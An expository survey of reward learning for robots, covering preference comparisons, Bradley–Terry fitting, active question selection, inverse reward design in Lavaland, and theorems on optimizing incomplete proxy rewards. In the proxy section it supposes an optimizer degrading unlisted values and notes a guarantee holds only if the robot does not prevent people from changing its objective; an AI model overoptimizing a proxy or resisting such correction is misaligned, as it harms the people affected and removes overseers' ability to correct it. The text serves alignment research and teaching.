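Suppose a person prefers trajectory B to trajectory A. If their reward is a weighted sum of feature totals, then w·Φ_B is at least as large as w·Φ_A, so

w·(Φ_B − Φ_A) ≥ 0.

The weight vectors that make the left-hand side zero form a plane through the origin. The answer rules out every weight vector on one side of that plane and keeps the half-space on the other.

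For the delivery robot, route A through the lobby has totals of (10, 4, 3) for progress, energy and steps near a person, and route B through the corridor has (8, 3, 0). The difference is (−2, −1, −3), so if the building's manager prefers B, the weights must satisfy

−2w₁ − w₂ − 3w₃ ≥ 0.

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5, this becomes w₃ ≤ −0.5, the same threshold as before. But a learner that starts from comparisons doesn't know the first two weights either, so it needs more answers. Suppose the manager also prefers B to the high-energy route C, with totals (9, 6, 0), and prefers C to A. These answers add the conditions −w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 0 and −w₁ + 2w₂ − 3w₃ ≥ 0.

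The weight vectors that satisfy all three conditions form a convex cone, so adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another that satisfies the conditions. Further answers can narrow the cone, but they can't determine the length of w, because the length doesn't affect any ranking.

A linear program can find weights inside the cone. As in Ng and Russell's problem, the all-zero vector satisfies every condition, so the program needs a rule for choosing a better vector. One such rule keeps each weight between −1 and 1 and maximizes the smallest margin by which a preferred route's reward exceeds the alternative's. For the three answers above, this gives w = (−1, −0.6, −1), with a smallest margin of 2.8.

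These weights reproduce all three answers, but they penalize progress. In every comparison, the preferred route happened to make less progress than the rejected one, so a negative weight on progress helps to explain the choices. A robot trained on these weights would stay at its dock, because staying scores 0 and route B scores −9.8. The manager's actual weights, (1, −0.5, −2), also lie in the cone, but the three answers give no reason to prefer them.

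Tien, He and colleagues studied this kind of error systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They found that irrelevant features, noisy answers and partially observed states all make it worse. Policies trained on a wrongly learned reward tended to move towards situations that were unlike those in the comparisons and had a high learned reward but a low true reward. The dock is a small example, since no question had included it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a related case from ordinary reinforcement learning, the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

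Asking the manager to compare route B with leaving the robot at its dock can correct the robot's error. If the manager prefers route B, then 8w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 0. Adding this to the condition from the choice of B over C gives 7w₁ ≥ 0, so the weight on progress can no longer be negative.

The penalty for steps near a person still has no upper limit. Each time the manager picks the safer route, we learn only a minimum size for the penalty, and a penalty a thousand times larger would fit equally well. Setting an upper limit requires an answer in which the manager accepts some exposure in return for something else. For instance, if the manager would rather have deliveries by route A than no deliveries, 10w₁ + 4w₂ + 3w₃ ≥ 0. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5, w₃ then lies between about −2.67 and −0.67.

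Linear conditions also make no allowance for mistakes. If the manager picks B over A in the morning and A over B in the afternoon, only weights that score the two routes equally satisfy both answers. With enough contradictions, the all-zero vector may be the only one left. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues let each condition fail by up to a chosen amount. They suggest starting with a large amount and reducing it until the set of acceptable rewards becomes empty or trivial.

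### Fitting weights to noisy answers

The more common approach assumes that people usually choose the better trajectory and sometimes don't. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers B to A is

P(B over A) = exp(w·Φ_B) / (exp(w·Φ_A) + exp(w·Φ_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·Δ)), where Δ = Φ_B − Φ_A.

This is Ziebart and colleagues' distribution over trajectories, applied to a choice between two. Under the weights (1, −0.5, −2), route B scores higher than route A by 6.5 − 2 = 4.5. Since exp(−4.5) is about 0.011, the manager picks B with probability 1/1.011, or about 0.989. If the third weight is −0.1 instead, B scores 1.2 lower than A and the probability falls to 0.23. If the two routes score equally, the probability is 0.5.

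To fit w, we look for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. If Δᵢ is the preferred trajectory's feature totals minus the rejected one's in question i, this means minimizing

L(w) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−w·Δᵢ)).

This is logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the feature differences as inputs and no constant term. The gradient of its loss is −Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)Δᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th answer under the current weights. Improbable answers therefore change the weights a lot, and an answer with pᵢ = 0.99 hardly changes them.

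The second derivative of L in any direction u is

Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(u·Δᵢ)².

Every term is a square multiplied by a positive number, so the curvature is never negative and L is convex. An optimizer therefore can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. This argument depends on the reward being linear in w, and it generally fails for a reward computed by a neural network.

The same formula shows when the answers can't determine the weights. If some direction u has u·Δᵢ = 0 for every question, L is flat in that direction, and w and w + u fit the data equally well. Suppose the delivery robot gets a fourth feature, steps in the lobby, and in every comparison the difference in that feature equals the difference in steps near a person. Then only the sum of the two weights affects the answers, so a penalty of 2 on people and 0 on the lobby fits as well as 0 on people and 2 on the lobby. The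 difference appears only when someone walks into the service corridor, where the second set of weights doesn't penalize passing close to them. If the two features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, L is nearly flat in that direction, and a few careless answers can shift the penalty from one feature to the other.

Another weakness of L is that no finite w is best when the answers are perfectly consistent. If weights predict every answer correctly, doubling them raises the probability of each one, so the fit can always be improved. Researchers therefore limit the length of w or start from a prior, a probability distribution over weights that makes extreme values unlikely.

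The Bradley–Terry model is also an assumption about people, and it may be wrong. Kim and colleagues tested a method based on it against their own linear program on random problems with ten states and two actions, using simulated evaluators who always chose the better trajectory. As the number of comparisons grew, the linear program's error fell faster than the Bradley–Terry method's. But evaluators who never make a mistake are the best possible case for linear conditions, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer linear conditions for real people.

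### Choosing the next question

People tire of answering questions, so most research on comparisons tries to learn more from each answer. Sadigh and colleagues introduced the volume removal method, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over weights and multiplies it by the likelihood of each answer. This shrinks the distribution's total volume, and the learner then asks the question expected to remove the most volume. Their algorithm also generates new trajectories that obey the dynamics of the system, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of recordings. In a driving simulation, it found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate new trajectories for them.

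In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in the volume removal objective. For two options, let p̄ be the probability of the first answer, averaged over all the weights the learner considers possible. The expected volume removed is then 2p̄(1 − p̄), which is largest at p̄ = 0.5. The learner can reach this maximum by showing the same trajectory twice, although the answer reveals nothing about the weights. They argue that the method works in practice only because its optimizer usually settles on a different question before it finds this one.

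They proposed choosing the question with the highest information gain instead:

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p_w).

Here p_w is the probability of the first answer under weights w, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals 1 for a fair coin. The first term is large when the learner can't predict the answer. The second is large when the person would be unsure even if the weights were known. A good question is therefore one the person can answer easily but whose answer the learner can't easily predict.

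For example, suppose the learner has narrowed the delivery robot's weights to two equally likely candidates, (1, −0.5, −2) and (1, −0.5, −0.1), which differ only in the penalty for steps near a person.

| Question | Chance of choosing the first route, penalty 2 | Chance of choosing the first route, penalty 0.1 | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or A? | 0.989 | 0.231 | 0.476 | 0.53 bits |
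| B or C? | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.470 | 0 |
| B or B? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Telling the two candidates apart takes one bit of information, and the first question is expected to provide about half a bit. The other two questions provide none, because both candidates predict the same answers to them. Volume removal nevertheless ranks the third question highest and gives the first two nearly the same score.

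The same problem appears in less extreme forms. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot learning how fast it should move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Splitting the range in half leads to a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which few people could tell apart.

The experiments in *Asking Easy Questions* covered four simulated tasks, including driving, tossing objects into baskets and reaching past obstacles. In tests with 100 randomly drawn weight vectors, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in all four tasks. In the user studies, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot. Each person received 15 questions from each method in random order. They rated the information gain questions as easier in every task. In driving and tossing, they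 also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

The same work reduces the burden further by letting people answer "about equal" when they see no clear difference, which lowered the number of wrong answers in simulation. The learner can also subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when no remaining question's gain exceeds its cost.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) again uses half-spaces and treats the person's answers as exact. Its method keeps the set of weights consistent with every answer so far and finds a central point in it, such as the analytic centre, which maximizes the product of the distances to the set's boundaries. The person is then asked to compare two trajectories that score equally under those central weights. The plane separating the two possible answers passes through the central point, so either answer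 removes a large part of the set.

For n features they give a bound of O(n log κ) questions, where κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the initial set and ε is the desired precision. The bound has this form because making a set 100 times narrower in each of n dimensions divides its volume by 100ⁿ. That takes n log₂ 100 questions if each one halves the volume, or about 66 for ten features. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the number of questions, while making the weights ten times more precise adds a few questions per feature.

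Shi and Knox invent the trajectories so that each comparison divides the possible weights in exactly the right place. They choose the feature differences they need and present two hypothetical outcomes with those differences. A designer can round the figures to make them readable, or shift them towards familiar cases. But the method doesn't check whether any robot could produce these outcomes, whereas Sadigh and colleagues required their trajectories to obey the system's dynamics.

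The method relies on answers that are consistent with the true weights. Every new plane passes through the remaining set, so either answer leaves some weights, and the recorded answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means the method can't detect a mistake. One wrong answer removes the true weights, and all later questions concern only the part of the set that remains.

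Mistakes also become more likely as the set shrinks. Suppose the true weights are within 0.01 of the dividing plane and the two outcomes differ by 10 units in the direction being tested. The better outcome then scores at most 0.1 higher, and a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks it at most 52.5% of the time. Larger differences would make the choice clearer but would require more extreme hypothetical outcomes.

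Shi and Knox also propose a way to choose the features before fitting any weights. A designer repeatedly asks why each objective matters, which might turn "avoid traffic" into "minimize time", and then lists measurable outcomes for each basic objective. Next, the designer draws a graph of which outcomes cause which and assigns each outcome a measurement cost. An outcome is covered if it is in the chosen list or if all its direct causes are covered. The list that covers every important outcome at the lowest total measurement cost corresponds to a minimum cut in a network, which standard algorithms find quickly.

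For example, suppose a robot's speed and the fullness of a cup together determine how much coffee spills. If speed and fullness are easier to measure than the spill, the algorithm selects those two and leaves out the spill. This removes redundant features, which are one source of the flat directions described above. But a weighted sum of the chosen features may still be inadequate. If coffee spills only when the cup is full and the robot is fast, the designer has to add the product of speed and fullness as a feature.

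Shi and Knox's paper contains proofs and algorithms but no experiments, either with people or in simulation, so nobody has yet measured how inconsistent answers or strange hypothetical outcomes affect the method.

### Features that demonstrations taught badly

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a different human limitation, that people attend to only a few things at once. Someone guiding a robot arm carrying coffee across a table may keep it well away from a laptop but forget about a person sitting nearby. The demonstrations then give good evidence about the laptop but misleading evidence about the person nearby.

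The standard way to combine demonstrations with comparisons, from *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), is to fit a distribution over weights to the demonstrations and update it after each comparison. If the demonstrations wrongly suggest that distance to people doesn't matter, the robot has to use its first comparison questions to correct that error.

Merker and colleagues avoid this by sorting the features into three categories: relevant and well taught, relevant but poorly taught, and irrelevant (such as the distance to an apple on the table). They use an earlier method from the same group to find the poorly taught features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations, and a language model to identify the irrelevant ones.

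They then build a new prior in blocks. First they approximate the distribution from the demonstrations by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. Then they edit it for each group:

- For well-taught features, they keep the mean and covariance from the demonstrations.
- For poorly taught features, they set the mean to zero and the precision, the inverse of the covariance, to zero as well. The prior is then flat, and only the comparisons determine these weights.
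- For irrelevant features, they set the mean to zero and the precision to a positive value, which keeps the weights close to zero. The value is higher when the language model labels the feature irrelevant more consistently over ten attempts.

They also remove all correlations between the groups. The questions come from the unmodified information gain formula. Since most of the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, the formula favours pairs of trajectories that differ in those features.

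The second part of the method is a short explanation with each question, such as "The robot is uncertain about how to handle distance to the human", followed by a request to focus on that feature. The learner then uses a modified Bradley–Terry model in which each feature has an attention factor β:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σₗ βₗ wₗ Δₗ)).

Every feature has the same positive β unless the person gives an explanation. β is then zero for every feature the explanation doesn't name, so the learner assumes that the person ignores those features.

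### Results in simulation

Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractors. In the Stove scene, a robot arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove, a person and an overhead rack. The relevant features are the distances to these three and how directly the utensil points at the person. In the Coffee scene, the arm carries a cup, and the relevant features are the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup stays.

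A simulated person provided ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the relevant features, then answered the learner's questions about pairs of trajectories from a large prepared set. The measure of success was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned weights ranked highest, scaled by the range of true rewards in the test set.

Over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the new prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the Stove scene, when the demonstrations neglected both the distance to the person and the direction of the utensil. The abstract reports this maximum, but the averages are a better guide to what a user could expect.

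Two further comparisons help explain the gain. Setting only the irrelevant weights close to zero improved on the standard method but did worse than the full prior, so removing the misleading evidence about neglected features also mattered. Replacing the original distribution with a Gaussian alone gave worse results than the standard method. The gain therefore comes from editing the blocks, and it outweighs the information lost in the Gaussian approximation.

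The prior depends on sorting the features correctly. If the method mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards good evidence and resets that weight's mean to zero. This happened with height above the table in the Coffee scene, and the learner started out worse than a version that knew the true groups. It needed several answers to recover what it had already learned from the demonstrations.

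In simulation, explanations made little difference to the new prior when there were two neglected features. With one neglected feature, performance rose after a few questions and then declined. The standard method's performance levelled off lower with explanations than without them in every setting.

This happens because the reward is a weighted sum, so if a person considers only the distance to the human, their answer depends on that weight alone. The answer shows whether the weight is positive or negative, but not whether a metre of distance from the human is worth more than a metre from the laptop. With more such answers, the learned weight on the human grows. The length of w can't exceed 1, so the other weights shrink, even though no answer gave a reason to reduce them. Merker and colleagues suggest having the person consider more features once the neglected one is clearer, but they haven't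 tested a schedule for doing so.

### Results with people and a real arm

Twelve people took part in the user study, which used the Coffee scene. Each person tried all four combinations of prior (old or new) and explanation (with or without). In each combination, they answered ten questions for a task that had neglected the laptop and ten for a task that had neglected the human. The order varied between participants.

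Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than expected from their separate effects. Each change alone beat the standard method, and the two did not differ significantly. Participants also found it easier to answer questions that came with explanations and to understand the purpose of those questions.

| Condition | Workload (0–100, lower is easier) | Mean preference rank (1 is best) |
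|---|---|---|
| Old prior, no explanation | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| New prior, no explanation | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Old prior, explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| New prior, explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Explanations significantly reduced reported workload, while the prior had no effect on it. The differences in preference rank were not significant. Some participants liked being told what to look at, but one said they liked balancing the features themselves, and another wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

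The study contradicts the simulation on whether explanations help with the old prior. They helped real people but hindered the simulated person, probably because real people, unlike the simulated person, don't weigh all eight features correctly without guidance. Participants may also have kept the other objectives in mind despite being asked to focus on one.

The design makes the task easier than it would be in a home. The researchers gave the method the correct groups of features, so the study doesn't test how well it detects neglected ones. The demonstrations came from a simulated teacher. The researchers also told participants the four objectives, showed them three good trajectories and scored the results against a fixed set of weights, so participants weren't expressing their own preferences. The study shows that people can convey a known reward through comparisons, but not how well the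 method would recover a reward that only the user knows.

Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of an earlier group, who had corrected the robot by physically guiding its arm. Physical demand was much lower for comparisons (3.8 versus 31.7). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 versus 24.2), but the difference was not significant with 12 people in each group.

Participants saw all trajectories in simulation because a query might show the arm swinging a mug at someone's head. A filter could block dangerous movements on a real robot, but the learner would then train only on acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues cite evidence that reward models trained on such data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

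The final test used a Franka arm carrying a knife in a kitchen with a stove and a cat. The three relevant features were the distances to the stove and the cat and how directly the blade pointed at the cat. All the learning took place in a simulated copy of the kitchen, and the real arm carried out only the best trajectories after ten questions. With the new prior, the knife stayed away from both the cat and the stove and pointed away from the cat, whichever feature the demonstrations had neglected. With the standard method, the knife passed closer to the cat or the stove when the demonstrations had neglected it.

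When the neglected feature was blade direction, even random questions gave similar results. Blade direction varied widely across the prepared trajectories and was only weakly correlated with the two distances, so many pairs gave clear evidence about it. Few trajectories stayed clear of both the cat and the stove in the small workspace, so few questions could teach the robot how to balance the two distances. Better question selection can't fully make up for this shortage.

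The stove feature also caused a problem in the kitchen. It measured distance to the centre of a large cooktop, so the gripper could pass close to the edge and still be scored as far away. A larger weight would push the arm farther from the centre in every direction, but no weight on this feature can distinguish a point just beyond the edge from a point over a burner at the same distance from the centre.

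## A feature the designer never weighed, shown by lava in a gridworld

Designers often write reward weights by hand and check them on a few situations they have in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ask what a robot should do when it meets something those situations didn't contain. They propose that the robot treat the written weights as evidence of what the designer wants rather than its definition.

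Lavaland is a test environment in which a robot moves in four directions on a grid. Each cell is grass, dirt, lava or a target. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and never enter lava, but she expects the robot to encounter only grass, dirt and targets. She therefore chooses weights that balance path length against time on grass, and tries them on a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then has to work on maps with 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

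In the simplest version, the feature vector has one indicator per terrain type, including lava, so lava has a weight. But nothing on the training map gives the designer a reason to choose that weight well. If she leaves it at zero, the reward function penalizes crossing lava less than crossing grass, and the robot drives through lava whenever that shortens the route.

### From written weights to a range of possible weights

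Call the written weights w̃ and the true ones w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write w̃ if it leads to good behaviour on the training map, as judged by w. Let μ(w̃) be the feature expectations of a robot that plans with w̃ on that map. The likelihood is then

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·μ(w̃)) / Z(w),

where β says how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adds up exp(β w·μ(v)) over every weight vector v that she could have written instead. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior over w gives the posterior, up to a constant.

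For example, suppose the training map offers two routes to the target. The direct route takes four steps, two of them on grass, and the detour takes seven steps on dirt. Each step scores −1, and the designer's weights send the robot on the detour. For simplicity, suppose she considered only one other set of weights, which would have sent it across the grass. If the true weight on grass is −3, the detour scores −7 and the direct route scores −4 − 6 = −10. With β = 1, the probability that she picks the weights leading to the detour is 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or 0.95. If the true weight is −1, the direct route scores −6 and the probability falls to 0.27. A weight of −30 gives a probability of almost exactly 1, barely higher than for −3. The inference therefore favours a substantial penalty on grass but doesn't determine its size. The designer's own weight on grass affects the inference only through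 the route it produced.

Neither route crosses lava, so the lava entry of μ(v) is zero for every v. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in both the numerator and Z(w), and its value does not affect the likelihood. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. The robot can use this lack of change to identify weights the designer never tested.

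Z(w) is hard to compute, but it can't be dropped because it depends on w. Without it, weights that give every trajectory a high reward would look probable, although they don't explain why the designer chose w̃. Each term in Z(w) requires solving a planning problem to find μ(v), there are usually infinitely many possible v, and the whole sum must be recomputed for every candidate w. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable.

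Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One draws a finite sample of weight vectors, plans with each of them on the training map and adds up the results. They found that it helped to include the candidate w in the sample. The other replaces the sum over weight vectors with a sum over trajectories:

Z(w) ≈ [Σ exp(w·Φ(τ))]^β.

This turns the problem into maximum entropy IRL. The robot plans with w̃ on the training map, records the resulting feature expectations, and then infers weights as if an expert had given it β demonstrations with those same expectations. A larger β represents more trust in the designer.

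### Planning for the worst case

A posterior over weights is not enough to make a robot cautious. Return is linear in the weights, so maximizing its average over the posterior gives the same plan as using the average weights, however wide the posterior is.

Suppose a shortcut on the new map saves three steps worth 1 each but crosses two lava cells, and the lava weight is equally likely to be −5, 0 or +5. The shortcut's advantage over the longer route is 3 plus twice the lava weight, which gives −7, 3 or 13. The average is 3, so an average-case planner takes the shortcut, while a worst-case planner takes the longer route because the advantage could be −7.

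Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case over a sample of weight vectors wᵢ from the posterior. The robot can choose the trajectory with the highest value of

minᵢ wᵢ·Φ(τ),

or it can take the minimum separately at each step and add up the results. The second rule is more conservative because each step can have a different worst case. It was also substantially more robust in their preliminary tests. They suggest that this is because the first rule needs a single sampled vector that is pessimistic about every dangerous terrain at once, while the second needs only one such vector for each terrain.

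Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. In the shortcut example, the longer route was the reference, so it scored zero under every weight. If the shortcut is the reference instead, the longer route scores 7, −3 or −13, depending on the weight. Its worst case, −13, is below the shortcut's zero, so the same planner now drives through the lava. An average-case planner avoids this problem because shifting all the features by a constant doesn't change its choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the starting state, the average features on the training map, and the total reward available across all trajectories. The training average worked best, probably because the new maps were so similar to the old one.

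*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses the same likelihood but combines evidence from separate weights that the designer chooses for several training environments, then plans with the posterior mean. This can correct the lava weight if one of the environments contains lava. If none does, the lava weight stays at its prior mean, and with the weights above, the robot takes the shortcut.

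### What happened in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often a run entered lava. When the features were terrain indicators, robots that combined the inference with worst-case planning reliably avoided the lava, unlike robots that planned with the weights as written.

A second version had two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always gave the same readings on the training map, but on the new maps one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. Only the sum of the two target weights had affected behaviour in training, so the posterior included every division of that sum between the sensors. The cautious robot headed for targets that both sensors registered. A literal robot whose designer had put the weight on the sensor that registered lava as a target drove to the lava.

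Two harder versions replaced the indicators with 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of known terrain, with values of 1 for targets, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The cautious robot still avoided lava, although it had no lava feature, because some of the weight vectors that fitted the training behaviour gave a low reward to lava's unusual numbers. In the other version, a classifier labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target, and the designer put weights on the labels. All methods did much worse in this version. The classifier had to give lava one of those three labels, and on many maps it labelled at least one lava cell as a target.

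The experiments used small grids and simulated designers, so they don't test whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the likelihood assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and leaves out systematic biases.

### Caution about harmless novelty

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, even, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a giant pot of gold. They propose that the robot should use the posterior to decide what to ask the designer. In the shortcut example, one comparison is enough. If she prefers three extra steps to crossing two lava cells, then 3 plus twice the lava weight is at most zero, which rules out both 0 and +5. If the new terrain is harmless, she picks the shortcut, which rules out −5. This only works if someone can answer before the robot has to act.

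How much a robot gives up also depends on the prior and on how caution is defined. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a cautious policy as one that keeps the variance of the reward low across sampled weights. Suppose the possible weights on a new terrain are 0, 5 and 10, so the shortcut's advantage is 3, 13 or 23. A worst-case planner takes the shortcut because it is better under every weight. But the variance is the same as it was for lava, so a planner that penalizes variance heavily enough avoids the shortcut.

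### When no feature registers the lava

All of this requires φ to respond to lava. Suppose the robot has indicators only for grass, dirt and target, and its classifier labels lava as dirt. A lava cell then has the same features as a dirt cell, so every weight vector gives both the same reward, and the shortcut's advantage is 3 under all of them. The worst case therefore equals the average, and even the most cautious planner drives into the lava. Asking the designer for better weights doesn't help, because no weights express what she wants.

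*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how bad the result can get when a robot optimizes an incomplete list of features. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility U is continuous and increases with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and increases with each attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot is given a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those, and it keeps changing the world to raise the proxy until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

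The theorem also requires that, for any utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, states far enough away in any direction are either impossible or have utility below u. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower, however low u is, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proof starts with the set of possible states whose utility is at least u. This set is compact, so it contains a state with the highest proxy value. From that state, slightly lowering an omitted attribute frees resources that the robot can use to raise a listed attribute. The proxy then exceeds its maximum within the set, so the new state must lie outside the set, with utility below u. A robot that keeps improving the proxy therefore has to leave the set.

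Suppose a state has two attributes, a and b, with utility U = a + b and the constraint exp(a) + exp(b) ≤ 2. The best state is a = b = 0, with utility 0. A robot whose proxy reward is a alone can lower b to −1 and raise a to 0.49, which reduces utility to −0.51. At b = −10, a is about 0.69 and utility is about −9.3. Lowering b by another 10 raises a by only about 0.00002, but the robot does it because the proxy still rises.

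The loss occurs even though utility in this example is a plain weighted sum. It comes from the constraint, under which each further increase in a requires a larger decrease in b. If the constraint were a + b ≤ 0, the robot could trade b for a at a constant rate without limit, and utility would stay at 0. The set of acceptable states would then be unbounded, so the theorem wouldn't apply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect overoptimization where attributes have diminishing value or rising opportunity costs.

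Their own example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the recommender starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with utility 16, and optimizes only the first two attributes. On the way it can pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility reaches its maximum of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, it ends near (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1. Optimizing the incomplete proxy can therefore raise utility at first, but continuing lowers it below its starting value.

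### What weakens the theorem

If the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitable proxy is an equal gain in utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this is difficult because the robot would have to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed for it.

People can also change the proxy as the world changes. With no further assumptions this achieves nothing, since a robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only as far as it needs to for the listed ones. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

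(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

If the proxy lists the most sensitive attributes, an efficient robot is guaranteed to improve utility near the current state. In the recommender example, the sensitivities at the start are 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the proxy is good. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities equal 0.1 and the robot should stop. The guarantee requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond, and not to prevent them from changing its objective.

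A different criticism is that a simplified proxy may still depend on every attribute, as Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization*, which also studies when maximizing a proxy is harmful. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up this suggestion in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, considering proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off wrongly, in a world where attributes are bounded. Such a proxy still leads to a state where no attribute can rise unless another falls, but it can be any such state, including the one people like least.

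Suppose people value 2a + b, with a and b at least zero and a² + b² ≤ 100. The best possible score is 22.4. A robot that maximizes a + 2b scores 17.9, while one that ignores a scores 10. Listing every attribute helps here, but a proxy with a tiny weight on a would do almost as badly as one that left it out. Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful proxies exist and do not estimate how often training would produce one. Experiments with badly weighted proxies for pandemic rules, insulin doses and traffic give more direct evidence.

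### Detecting that no weights fit

A robot can sometimes detect that its feature list is incomplete. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the maximum entropy model with an extra factor β, which measures how consistently a person follows the cost weights θ. A trajectory τ with features Φ(τ) then has probability proportional to exp(−β θ·Φ(τ)). Most methods fix β, but this one restricts θ to length 1 and infers the two together. If some θ explains the person's behaviour, the inferred β for that θ is high. If the best β is low for every θ, the person looks almost random under all possible weights, probably because they care about something the robot doesn't measure.

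In one test, 12 people guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, confidence was low for all weights.

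The method failed when people stood in a different place, because some chose paths that avoided the laptop as well as their own bodies. The robot inferred with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop. Pooling all 12 demonstrations reduced its confidence, because other people had taken paths close to the laptop. The robot made the reverse error when people were asked to keep the cup near the table. They lowered the cup gradually, but the feature rewarded lowering it at once, so single demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature.

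For corrections during a task, the robot has to decide within moments. Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, and estimate

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets how much people mind the effort. If someone pushes the arm straight down, and the robot knows about distance to the table, u is close to u* and β is large. If they twist the cup upright and happen to lower it slightly, most of the effort has no effect on the table feature, so β is small. The robot then changes its weights less, or not at all.

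Another 12 people compared this method with a version that kept β fixed. Estimating β led to significantly better final behaviour when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and made no detectable difference when the robot had it. With estimated β, participants also reported less unwanted learning and less need to undo their own corrections, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The method prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing, but does not make it hold the cup upright.

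### Teaching the missing feature

The robot then needs a new feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the person teach it directly through feature traces, which are movements along which the feature's value should fall steadily. To teach the robot about distance from a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

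Each pair of states on a trace therefore gives a comparison in which the earlier state should have the higher value. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry model. Further pairs train it to give all traces about the same starting value and about the same final value. Ten traces of 39 states each, a typical length in the experiments, give 7,500 comparisons in total. The robot adds the new feature to φ with a weight of zero, so the reward is still a weighted sum but has one more term. It then uses the correction it couldn't explain earlier to update the new weight.

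Using a real arm, Bobu and colleagues compared learning from feature traces with a deep version of maximum entropy IRL, which was also given the known features and learned a neural network reward from full demonstrations. In three tasks with one missing feature each, feature traces gave a more accurate reward at every amount of data, and the resulting movements scored better under the true reward. Twelve people then taught features in a simulator by dragging the arm with a cursor. Rewards built on their features were still more accurate than rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, although the weights on their features were set using corrections from experts.

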